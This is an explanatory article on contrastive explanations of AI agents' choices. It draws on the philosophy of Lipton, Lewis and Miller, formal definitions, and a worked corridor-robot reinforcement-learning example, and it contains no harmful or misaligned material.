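# Explaining why an agent chose one action rather than another

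## What does it mean to ask why an agent did one thing rather than another?

A contrastive explanation says why one thing happened rather than some particular other thing. People mostly want this kind of explanation, even when they don't name the alternative. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, uses the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The asker may have expected her to leave the door shut, open the window, or let Michael get up and do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected the door to stay shut, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do that too.

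Much of the research on artificial agents starts from the work of the philosopher Peter Lipton, who called what happened the "fact" and the alternative that did not happen the "foil". A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, though the asker may leave Q unstated. A contrastive explanation answers the question by citing only what separates P from Q. A full explanation gives all the reasons for P without reference to any foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) calls such explanations "unilateral".

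A contrastive explanation can be much shorter than a full one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that gets coffee, choosing its actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The agent picks up its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann (whose office also has coffee) was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the question is why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer is only that it had its own card and preferred that one. Winikoff uses the foil, here taking a colleague's card, to filter out reasons such as wanting kitchen coffee, which would have been just as good a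 reason to borrow a card.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Winikoff's agent follows plans that a programmer wrote. Many other agents learn what to do by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, meaning a description of its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the designer has set to be high when things go well and low or negative when they don't. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Some policies fix a single action for each state. Others give every available action a probability, which is the standard case in *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026).

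A reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, so the agent has to learn to pursue a sum of rewards and not just the next one. Later rewards usually count for less in that sum, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The difference is a mild incentive to finish sooner. With γ = 0, the agent would consider only the immediate reward. Not discounting at all (γ = 1) is acceptable when the length of the task is known in advance.

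The quantity that matters most for contrasts is the action value, or Q-value. This is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action, π is the policy, *r*₀ is the reward from the first step, *r*₁ is the reward from the next, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible random outcomes. The action *a* can be any action, including one the policy would never choose. So the foil has an action value just as the fact does, and the two can be compared directly. An agent that acts on its action values takes the action with the highest value.

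Another way to examine what could have happened if the agent had acted differently is to use a rollout, a simulated run of the agent forward from a given state. A rollout can begin with the action the agent chose or with a different one. The average total reward over many rollouts that begin with the same action and then follow the policy approximates that action's value.

Explaining an agent differs from explaining a program that sorts photographs, which handles each photograph on its own. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that an agent arrives in a state because of what it did in earlier ones. The reason for an action may therefore lie many steps ahead, so a question about two actions is often a question about the futures they would lead to.

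The fact can also be a sequence of actions or a whole policy, and so can the foil. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a user who watches an agent cross a grid and asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

### A robot at a junction

An invented example, the corridor robot, keeps the arithmetic small. A delivery robot has reached a junction in a building and has three actions open to it:

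- Right takes 40 seconds and passes 1 person.
- Left takes 20 seconds and passes 7 people.
- Wait means holding at the junction for a while before going on. The trip then takes 60 seconds and passes 1 person, but there is only a 90% chance that the recipient still accepts the delivery.

An accepted delivery is worth 10. Each second subtracts 0.1, and each bump subtracts 10. The robot has a 5% chance of a bump with each person it passes, so passing one person lowers the expected total by 0.5. The trip is short, so we leave out discounting (γ = 1).

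| Action | Expected reward for delivery | Cost of time | Expected cost of bumps | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Left | 10 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The robot goes Right. A full explanation of that would have to go through every cell of the table.

Someone who asks "why not Left?" needs much less information. The delivery is equally certain either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Going Left would save 20 seconds, a gain of 2, but would also mean passing six more people, an expected loss of 3, so Right is better by 1.

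"Why not Wait?" has a different answer. The number of people passed doesn't matter here, because the robot passes one person whether it waits or goes right. Waiting would take 20 more seconds, a loss of 2, and would add a 10% chance of a refused delivery, an expected loss of 1. Right is therefore better than Wait by 3.

"There is only one person in the right corridor" is thus the main part of the answer to "why Right rather than Left?", but it is irrelevant to "why Right rather than Wait?" Time matters in both comparisons, but it counts against Right in one and in its favour in the other. Both questions have the same fact, the choice of Right, but different foils. Dazeley and colleagues note that any action the agent did not select can serve as the foil. If a person just asks "why Right?", the robot's designers must also work out which foil that person has in mind.

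### Two kinds of answer to "why not Left?"

The answer about Left so far has been an outcome-based contrast, an explanation that compares what follows from the fact with what would have followed from the foil. The comparison can be in units of reward, as above, or in events. For example, over a hundred trips, going Left would produce about 35 bumps and going Right about 5, but Left would save a little over half an hour in total.

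*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) builds contrasts of this kind for a simulated car on a highway. The program forces the car to take an action it did not choose, lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps (seven in their studies), and displays that run next to the real one. For the corridor robot, a single pair of runs would usually be misleading. If the chances of bumping into different people are independent, the robot would get past all seven people without a bump about 70% of the time (0.95 to the seventh power). Most single runs of Left would therefore show the robot arriving 20 seconds sooner without bumping into anyone, and a viewer might reasonably conclude that it had chosen badly, even though Left is worse on average.

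A state-based contrast explains what would have to be different for the agent to choose the foil. If there are *n* people in the left corridor, Left is worth 10 − 2 − 0.5*n*, or 8 − 0.5*n*. Right is worth 5.5, so Left is worth more only when *n* is below 5. The robot would therefore have gone Left if there had been four or fewer people there. With exactly five, the two actions tie. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to agents that play video games. Its method looks for a game image that differs as little as possible from the real one but leads the agent to take the other action.

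Each kind of answer leaves out something the other supplies. A person who hears only that Left means more bumps can't tell whether one person fewer would have changed the robot's choice. (It wouldn't have, because Left is worth 5.0 with six people.) Someone told only "four or fewer" can predict what the robot will do the next time the left corridor is busy, but doesn't learn why a busy corridor is a problem and might guess that crowds slow the robot down. Changing something other than the number of people could also make the robot go Left. It would do so if the right corridor took more than 50 seconds, or if the penalty for a bump were less than about 6.7 instead of 10, though the second change is to the robot's priorities and not to its surroundings.

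### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Both kinds of answer involve something that did not happen, and researchers have called both "counterfactual". That word also has an older use in the theory of causation, which Miller distinguishes from the foil. To judge whether one event caused another, people imagine that the first had not occurred and ask whether the second would have occurred anyway. This varies the cause, whereas a foil is an alternative to the outcome being explained. "Why Right rather than Left?" varies the outcome, which is the robot's action, while "What if there had been four people on the left?" varies one of its causes. Winikoff similarly distinguishes contrastive questions, about why the agent did what it did rather than an alternative, from counterfactual questions, which are hypotheticals about something it did not do.

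In machine learning, "counterfactual explanation" usually has a narrower sense, which comes from work on classifiers. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the standard version, an explanation of how a model's input could change to make it produce a different output. If a program rejects a loan application, for example, a counterfactual explanation identifies what the applicant could change to get approved. The paper describes most contrastive explanations in reinforcement learning, however, as comparisons of the outcomes of two actions.

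An explanation can be both contrastive and counterfactual, because "contrastive" describes the question and "counterfactual" describes what the answer varies. A state-based contrast is both, since it answers a question about a particular foil, Left, by varying a cause, the number of people.

They can also differ, as the question about Wait shows. The contrastive answer was that waiting takes 20 more seconds and risks a refused delivery. Both differences are real, but removing either one alone would not change the robot's choice. Wait would be worth only 3.5 if acceptance were certain, and only 4.5 if waiting took no extra time, so the robot would still go Right. Removing both would only bring Wait level with Right at 5.5. A true and complete list of what separates two actions therefore may not show how to get the agent to switch.

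Authors use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. Amitai and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as an answer to "Why p rather than q?", which Miller would call a contrastive explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term to alternative actions that would have led to better results. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) uses it for an account of which past events would have brought about the foil. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) uses "counterfactual" to distinguish contrasts with a foil that did not happen from contrasts between two things that both happened.

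Dazeley and colleagues use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" both ways in a single survey. In their list of questions a user might ask an agent, the counterfactual question is what would have to change in the agent's perception for it to select another action. A little later, they write that a contrastive explanation "details what change was needed to get a particular outcome", which is almost the same thing, and that a counterfactual predicts what would happen from a different starting point. Checking what an author varies is therefore safer than relying on the label.

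Some of the confusion is understandable. Buçinca and colleagues observe that the two kinds of explanation are distinct when there are many possible outputs but hard to tell apart when there are only two. If the corridor robot could only go Left or Right, the question "why Right?" would have just one possible foil among its actions, and any change that stopped it from going Right would send it Left. This no longer holds when the robot can also Wait. If the right corridor took 55 seconds, Right would be worth 4.0 and the robot would go Left instead, but knowing this wouldn't tell someone why it didn't wait.

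## Why does the right explanation depend on the alternative?

The corridor robot's choice of Right has one set of causes, but "why not Left?" and "why not Wait?" have different answers. Philosophers worked out how this can happen, mainly in the 1980s, using examples about people.

In a well-known story, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story in 1981, as Miller recounts in *Contrastive explanation* (2021). Garfinkel concluded that people always explain a state of affairs relative to "a definite space of alternatives", and that the same words can express questions about different spaces.

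Bas van Fraassen made a similar case at about the same time. On his account, a why-question has a topic, P, and a contrast class, a set of possibilities that includes P. The asker assumes that P is true and everything else in the class is false. If someone asks the corridor robot "why Right?", the class might be Right, Left and Wait, or only Right and Left. The answer has to be true and relevant, and a separate relation determines which facts are relevant.

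Germund Hesslow (1983, 1988) argued that the contrast determines which causes are relevant. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen, dry hay and the lack of sprinklers were also causes, but most people would accept the cigarette as the explanation. Hesslow's reason is that they are comparing this barn with ordinary barns, which also have oxygen, dry hay and no sprinklers. He proposed two tests for an explanatory cause. The other barns would also have burned if they had had it, and this barn would not have burned without it. The cigarette passes both tests. Oxygen fails the first because the other barns have it and did not burn.

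The result changes if we compare this barn with others where someone dropped a cigarette but sprinklers put out the fire. The cigarette now fails the first test and the lack of sprinklers passes both, although nothing about the fire has changed.

David Lewis approached contrasts through a general theory of explanation. In *Causal Explanation*, he holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, meaning all the events it depends on, directly or through a chain. A car crash may depend on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. It also depends on the upbringing that made the driver reckless, the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could list everything, so anyone explaining an event has to select from its causal history.

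The alternative, or foil, narrows down which causes explain a choice. Lewis's example was his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. Another cause of the visit was that he liked to go where he had good friends. But he had good friends in Oxford too, so having friends in Melbourne doesn't explain why he chose it over Oxford.

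### Where Lewis and Lipton disagree

Under Lewis's rule, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Applying the rule requires imagining a history in which Q happened. The invitation from Monash satisfies the rule because it would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford.

Lipton objects in *Making a Difference* that Lewis's rule accepts some causes that don't explain the choice. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still satisfy the rule, because it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, since both had invited him.

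Lipton's own rule, the difference condition, requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the actual history of not-Q, meaning the events that led to Q not happening. If only Monash invited Lewis, that history contains no Oxford invitation, so the Monash invitation explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. If both invited him, the Monash invitation has a counterpart and doesn't explain the choice.

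Miller puts the two rules side by side in symbols. Here *H* is a history, the arrow means "causes" (or would cause), and *c* and *c′* are events:

$$\text{Lewis:}\quad c \rightsquigarrow P,\;\; c \not\rightsquigarrow Q,\quad \text{where } c\in H_P,\; c\notin H_Q$$

$$\text{Lipton:}\quad c \rightsquigarrow P,\;\; c' \rightsquigarrow Q,\quad \text{where } c\in H_P,\; c'\notin H_{\text{not-}Q}$$

Lewis's rule concerns one event and two histories, and the history of Q is hypothetical. Lipton's rule concerns two events, one present and one missing, and both histories are actual. The second formula is slightly stricter than Lipton's wording because it requires that the missing event would have helped to cause Q, a requirement Lipton leaves open.

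Suppose the left corridor in the robot example also has one person in it but takes 50 seconds. Left is then worth 4.5 and Right is still worth 5.5, and the whole difference is due to time. "There is only one person in the right corridor" still satisfies Lewis's rule, because it is a cause of going Right and would not have been a cause of going Left. A program using Lewis's rule could therefore offer it as the explanation. Lipton's rule excludes it because the left corridor also has only one person in it.

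Lipton considers fixing Lewis's rule by referring to kinds of cause instead of particular causes, but finds that this makes the rule too strict. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, then an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. The revised rule would therefore reject "because Monash invited me" even when Monash was the only university that did.

### Temple's objection

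Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that the contrastive question "why P rather than Q?" is equivalent to the ordinary question "why P and not Q?", because anyone who asks it assumes that P happened and Q did not. If he is right, a good enough explanation of what an agent did would also answer every contrastive question about it.

Lipton replies that explaining a conjunction takes more knowledge than answering a contrastive question. Miller illustrates this with a program that identifies insects and spiders from their features. Someone who knows only the number of wings can say that the program called an image a bee rather than a fly because the insect has four wings instead of two. They couldn't fully explain why the program called it a bee, because that also depends on its legs, eyes and stinger.

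Lipton also considers a two-step version of the view, which he calls the exclusion model, in which we explain P and then point out that P ruled out Q. On this model, whatever explained why Johnson rather than Christie won a race would also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. But if Johnson and Williams both took steroids and Christie didn't, steroids may explain why Johnson beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams. In other cases, P doesn't rule out Q at all. Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis. Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from developing it too, yet "only Smith had untreated syphilis" is a good answer.

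The robot can do only one thing at the junction, so "Right and not Left" and "Right and not Wait" are each true exactly when "Right" is true. The questions "why not Left?" and "why not Wait?" have different answers, even though they would have the same answer if they were only about why those conjunctions are true.

Lipton has the stronger argument, though part of Temple's idea survives. In his 1990 article on contrastive explanation, Lipton described the question as a request to explain P on the assumption that either P or Q happened. Miller includes a similar theorem that if exactly one of P and Q must occur, the ordinary causes of P are the same as the P half of the contrastive causes. A contrastive question can thus be rewritten as a plain one, as long as the plain question includes the foil in its assumptions. Some philosophers still defend reductions of this kind. On either view, an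 agent that explains its own actions needs information about the foil.

### What the fact and the foil must share

Lipton modelled the difference condition on John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which finds causes by comparing a case in which the effect occurs with a case that is as similar as possible but in which it doesn't. If Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't, and syphilis is the only plausibly relevant difference between their medical histories, then syphilis is a cause of Smith's paresis.

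For the same reason, Lipton required the fact and the foil of a sensible contrastive question to have largely similar histories. Their differences stand out only against a common background. Going Right and going Left share the same junction, the same parcel, and the same rewards and penalties. "Why did the robot go Right rather than the lift breaking down?" compares events with almost no common background, and they differ in so many ways that it's hard to know where an answer should start.

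Lipton thinks Jones is a stand-in. People want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy, and the ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself. Since that is impossible, they compare him with the most similar person available. Researchers can get much closer to the ideal experiment with a simulated agent, because they can return it to the same state, change one thing, and see whether it acts differently.

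People name a specific foil instead of asking "why P rather than not P?" because P can fail to happen in many ways. As Lipton says of the race, if Johnson had not won, we can't tell what would have been different beforehand. The robot might have failed to go Right because it went Left, because it waited, or because its battery was flat. Naming Left as the foil limits the question to the first of these.

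Lipton acknowledges that the difference condition leaves some questions open, including what "corresponding" means. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis to visit either, but that doesn't help explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. People can usually tell which absence matters, but a program would need a rule. Lavelle and Botterill, in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, propose amending Lipton's condition to explain why only some absences count.

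Another gap appears when the cause has nothing to correspond to. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise. The robot's question about Left is easier because the building has two corridors to compare, while "Why did the robot speed up rather than slow down?" is more like the thermometer case.

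The most important gap for agents is how to handle several differences. For the robot, the extra people count against Left and the time saved counts in its favour. The difference condition identifies both but doesn't weigh them against each other, whereas the robot's action values do. An explainer without numbers like these could list true differences and still leave the asker unsure which decided the choice.

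### How people explain things to each other

The evidence so far has been philosophers' judgments about examples. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that ordinary explanations also depend on a contrast, because people explain why something happened in one case "but not in some counterfactual contrast case". People tend to ask why when something surprises them, so when they don't state the alternative, it is usually what they expected instead.

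The explainer can therefore use the foil to work out some of what the asker doesn't understand. Miller gives the example of a program that correctly labels a photograph of a crow. If someone asks why it chose "crow" instead of "magpie", they already know the picture shows a bird. It would help to mention the magpie's white markings, but not the beak and feathers, which both birds have. Miller connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which include saying as much as the listener needs and no more.

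Miller's survey covered over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, though it discusses only a smaller set chosen for being relevant and current. The first of its four main findings is that people seek explanations in response to particular foils. Another is that people rarely want all the causes of an event and instead choose one or two, with some bias. A foil narrows the choice, but several causes may still explain the difference between the fact and the foil.

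The other two findings are that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that they fit their explanations to what they think the listener believes. For the corridor robot, "there are seven people on the left" should therefore work better than "the expected number of bumps is 0.35", even though the second is closer to what the robot computes.

Some evidence suggests that people do the same with machines. MYCIN, an early expert system for medical diagnosis, let users ask why it had not done something. Miller cites a later study, from 2009, which found that "why not?" questions were important to people using context-aware applications, and another from the same year which found that users of a virtual pilot particularly wanted information about contrast cases.

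All this is good evidence about which questions people ask and how they answer one another, and it gives designers a reason to expect that someone questioning an agent has a foil in mind. Experiments with users are still needed to show whether contrasts generated by a program are useful. A person explaining something to a friend can usually guess the foil and notice when the answer misses the point, but a program may be unable to do either.

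### "Rather than" and "but"

The robot could not have gone both Right and Left, but Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill. Petri Ylikoski argued in 2007 that these cases involve two kinds of question. The first kind compares what happened in a single process with an imagined alternative. The second compares events in two different processes, and Ylikoski calls the second event a "surrogate". Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber had earlier divided this second kind into questions that compare two objects and questions that compare one object at two times.

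Miller's formal account keeps Ylikoski's division between "Why P rather than Q?", which is about one situation and a hypothetical foil, and "Why P here, but Q there?", which is about two actual situations. In the first section, the corridor robot was asked a question of the first kind, "Why did you go Right rather than Left?" For an example of the second kind, suppose the left corridor had only three people in it yesterday, so Left was worth 6.5 and the robot took it. Someone might then ask, "Why did you go Right today but Left yesterday?" The answer is that the left corridor had three people in it yesterday and has seven today. The robot can answer this from its records alone, but to answer the "rather than" question it has to work out how many people would have made Left the better choice.

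"But" questions can also be about an agent that has changed. Miller allows the two situations to involve different versions of a system, so a user could ask why a robot now goes Right when it went Left before an update. The answer could be a change in the robot's rules. When Miller wrote, he knew of no AI work on questions of this kind, although some doctors using a diagnostic system had asked to see earlier patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

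Miller states his definitions in terms of structural causal models. A model of this type is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each one from the values of others. To test for a cause, one overrides a variable, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates. In the simple cases below, a value is a cause of an event if both are actual and changing that value alone would have prevented the event. (Sometimes it takes several changes together. The smallest set that works is then the cause, and its members are partial causes.)

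A contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variable or variables, such as "four wings" and "two wings". For a "rather than" question, the pair must meet these conditions:

1. The first value is at least a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil is false in the actual situation.
3. The second value would be at least a partial cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows.
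4. The two values differ, which is Miller's version of the difference condition.
5. The pair covers as many variables as it can while meeting the other conditions.

For a "but" question, the second value only has to be a cause of what happened in the other actual situation. The third condition bears on the earlier dispute. Miller sets out to formalise Lipton's account, but when there is only one actual situation, he needs an imagined one in which Q happens. Lewis used imagined situations of this kind, and Lipton wanted to avoid them.

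A contrastive explanation must also tell the asker something new. Miller represents what the asker knows as the set of situations they still consider possible. The cited values must hold in some of these situations and not in others, so that the explanation rules some of them out.

### A planner with two actions

Miller's example of an agent is a planner that chooses actions to reach goals:

| Action | Precondition | What it achieves |
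|---|---|---|
| A1 | P1 | G1 and G3 |
| A2 | P2 | G2 and G3 |

The planner selects an action if the action achieves at least one goal and its precondition holds. The planner can select both actions at once.

In the "but" version, the planner chooses an action on two occasions, with G3 as its only goal each time. On the first, P1 holds and P2 doesn't, so the planner selects A1. On the second, P2 holds and P1 doesn't, so it selects A2. Someone asks why the planner chose A1 and not A2 the first time, but A2 and not A1 the second time.

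The goals were the same on both occasions, so they fail the difference condition and are not part of the explanation, even though the asker may not know what they were. Both preconditions changed. On the first occasion, the planner would not have selected A1 if P1 had failed, and it would have selected A2 as well if P2 had held. So "P1" and "not P2" are both causes of its selecting A1 without A2. The same reasoning applies to the second occasion with the roles swapped. The explanation is therefore the pair "P1 and not P2" and "P2 and not P1". If the question were about A1 alone, without "and not A2", P2 would not be a cause, because it has no effect on whether the planner selects A1.

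To count as an explanation, the answer must also tell the asker something they couldn't already infer. An asker who knows the planner's rules can infer that P1 held on the first occasion, because otherwise the planner couldn't have selected A1. They can't infer that P2 failed, since the planner might have left out A2 because neither G2 nor G3 was a goal. If they already knew that G3 was the goal both times, they could infer the whole answer, and it would not count as an explanation.

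For a "rather than" version, let G1 be the only goal and let both preconditions hold. The planner selects A1 and leaves out A2, which would achieve nothing it wants. The asker wants to know why it selected A1 without A2, rather than A2 without A1. Apart from the actions themselves, which would only restate the question, there are five variables to check:

| Variable | Actual value | Effect of changing it alone | Does it give a contrastive cause? |
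|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | a goal | A1 drops out | Yes |
| P1 | holds | A1 drops out | Yes |
| G2 | not a goal | the planner adds A2 | Yes |
| G3 | not a goal | the planner adds A2 | Yes |
| P2 | holds | none | No |

Each "yes" also needs a hypothetical situation in which the opposite value helps to cause the foil. For G1 and G2, that could be a situation where G2 is the only goal. For P1, it could be one where P1 fails and G2 is a goal, and for G3, one where P1 fails and G3 is a goal. The planner selects only A2 in all of these situations. Four pairs therefore meet the definition of a contrastive cause, so the definition doesn't narrow them to one answer.

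What the asker already knows can determine which explanation is right. Suppose they know the rules, and know that G1 was a goal and G3 was not. When they see that A1 was selected, they can infer that P1 held. They also know that A2 was missing either its goal, G2, or its precondition, P2, but not both. The one remaining answer is that G2 was not a goal. The asker doesn't already know this, and it is a cause in every situation they still consider possible in which G2 is not a goal. If both might have been missing, there would be a possible situation in which adding G2 as a goal made no difference. If the asker had already known that P2 held, they could have inferred the answer and would have needed no explanation.

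As with the question about Wait, the answer does not list every change needed to get the foil. If G2 had been a goal as well as G1, the planner would have selected both actions. Getting A2 alone would also require removing G1 from the goals or making P1 fail.

Miller's planner has a third action, A3, which has no precondition and makes P2 true. If G2 is the only goal and P2 is false, the planner selects A3 first. Someone who knows the rules and goals and sees which actions the planner selected might ask, "Why A3 rather than A2?" On Miller's definition, this question has no explanation, because that person can already infer that P2 is false. For someone who doesn't know that A2 requires P2, the explanation is that rule. The same question can therefore require a fact about the situation, a fact about how the agent works, or no explanation.

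### Revising the definition

Miller's definition of explanation uses a looser notion of cause than these examples do. A set of facts can count as a cause if changing some of them would have prevented the event, so a cause can include irrelevant facts. He took this notion from an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Halpern has since revised.

*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* illustrates the problem using the example of a forest fire. Lightning is enough to start the fire, and so is a dropped match if someone has spilled benzine. Someone who knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, benzine had been spilled, asks why there was a fire rather than no fire. Under Miller's definition, both "nobody dropped a match" and "somebody dropped a match" count as explanations.

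The paper proposes two replacements, one based on Halpern's revision and the other on a later definition by Borner. The absence of a match doesn't count as an explanation of the fire under either. The two differ in how much an explanation must spell out. Under Halpern's version, the match alone is an ordinary explanation of the fire, because the asker can infer that there must have been benzine. Borner objects that this gives people the fewest clues from which they could in principle work out the rest. Real people don't draw every available inference. The objection also applies to Miller's idea of news, since something an asker could infer but hasn't would still be news to them.

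All three definitions fit one template, which can use any definition of an ordinary, non-contrastive explanation. The template pairs part of an explanation of P with part of what would explain Q in some altered situation. The two parts must give different values to the same variables and cover as many variables as possible. This works only if P and Q can't both be true, an assumption that Miller's proof left implicit. A contrastive explanation built this way is only as good as the ordinary definition it uses. If that definition lets in irrelevant facts, adding a foil doesn't remove them and can make the result stranger, as in the missing match example.

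### Contrasts as short formulas

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, take a different approach, using logic instead of causal models. Their answer to a contrastive question has three parts: a formula θ that holds only on the fact's side, a formula θ′ that holds only on the other side, and a formula χ that the two sides share. For two actual cases, *S* and *S′*, the requirement is

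$$S \models \theta\wedge\chi \models P\wedge\neg Q \qquad\text{and}\qquad S' \models \theta'\wedge\chi \models Q\wedge\neg P$$

where ⊨ means "guarantees". In words, the first case has the features θ and χ, and these are enough to make P true and Q false. The second case has θ′ and χ, which are enough for the reverse. Among all the answers that qualify, the method picks the shortest in total, and if there is a tie it prefers the one with the longest shared part. That preference resembles Lipton's demand for a similar history. If the question is why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "can't fly" belongs in the shared part if it belongs anywhere.

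A "rather than" question concerns only one actual case, and Geibinger and colleagues find that such a question can mean two things. In their example, a program classifies a bird as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The question is why the program classified a large bird with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing as a pelican rather than a seagull.

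One version of the problem looks for the smallest change to the bird. It gives the answer that the bird has a pouch and is large, and would be a seagull if it were small and had no pouch. The other version looks for the shortest reasons for each label. It gives the answer that the bird has a pouch, and would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing. This answer changes three features of the bird instead of two, but it lists only four conditions in total. Leaving out the grey wing would bring the total to five, because the answer would then have to list the white body and webbed feet. The shortest explanation therefore describes a seagull less like the actual bird, and a listener might wrongly conclude that the grey wing was essential.

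These answers are hard to compute. Geibinger and colleagues prove that several of their problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the inputs are formulas of propositional logic, which are built from true-or-false statements using "and", "or" and "not". Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Even checking a proposed answer to these problems is hard, because the program must confirm that the formulas guarantee the result for every combination of true and false. The proof covers the problem with two actual cases, the problem of comparing two properties in general, and the search for the shortest single feature that separates them. They also prove it for simplified versions of both "rather than" problems, in which every part of the answer must be a plain list of features, but leave the difficulty of the full versions open.

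This kind of result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out quick answers for small systems. Geibinger and colleagues ran their program on three decision trees, which classify irises, wines and types of glass using at most four yes-or-no tests in a row. For an iris that the tree labelled versicolor and not virginica, the contrast was a single feature, a petal no more than 1.65 cm wide. If the petal had been wider, the tree would have labelled the iris virginica. The shared part was that the petal was between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long. The largest of the three examples had seven yes-or-no features, far fewer than most learned agents receive at each step.

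## How is the alternative for comparison chosen?

Lewis, Lipton and Miller work with questions that already contain a foil. People who ask about an agent often leave the foil out, so the explainer has to choose one. For example, someone who sees the corridor robot go Right might ask "why Right?" when they want to know why it didn't wait at the junction. There are several ways to choose the foil, and each relies on an assumption about the person or the agent.

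### Letting the person name it

The simplest way is to let the user name the alternative in the question, as in "why Right rather than Wait?" Winikoff recommends this because the alternative in the explanation should match what the user expected.

A program that makes plans or schedules can treat the named foil as an extra requirement. The tool in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) builds a second plan that includes the user's suggested change and compares it with the original. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) also turns a user's question into extra constraints on an optimisation problem, though its method doesn't compare the two solutions directly. For the corridor robot, the constraint would be that the first action is Wait. The program would still have to decide what the robot does after that to work out the consequences.

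To name the foil, a person must have a particular one in mind and be able to express it in terms the program can handle, which can be hard. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, report that lay users in a pilot study often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range of them. The researchers therefore added a language model that suggests one to three questions at a time. In the main study, people using this version took 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from the suggestions. The suggestions get people asking, but someone who clicks on one may be adopting the program's foil instead of expressing their own.

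### Reading it out of the question

The same system also lets people type questions in their own words. The task is to plan a family's afternoon when there isn't time for everything, and a small version has three goals: shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. Dinner clashes with the match, and the current plan includes the match. If the user types "How can I find time to cook dinner?", a language model identifies the type of question (how to achieve a goal) and the goal (cooking dinner), so the foil is any plan that includes cooking dinner. A separate algorithm works out which goals conflict, and a language model turns the result into a sentence telling the user that they would have to cancel the match.

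Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly selected questions by hand and found that the model had identified both the type and the goal correctly in 91% of them. Most of the errors were minor, such as unnecessary requests for clarification. However, the researchers had switched off the part of the system that creates new goals, so the model only had to match each question to a list of goals it already had.

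These users had stated the foil, but Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied questions that leave it out. They gave about 200 people 15 short stories, three versions each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room and someone asks why. The asker might want to know why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, or why Sally opened the window rather than Frank, who wanted cooler air.

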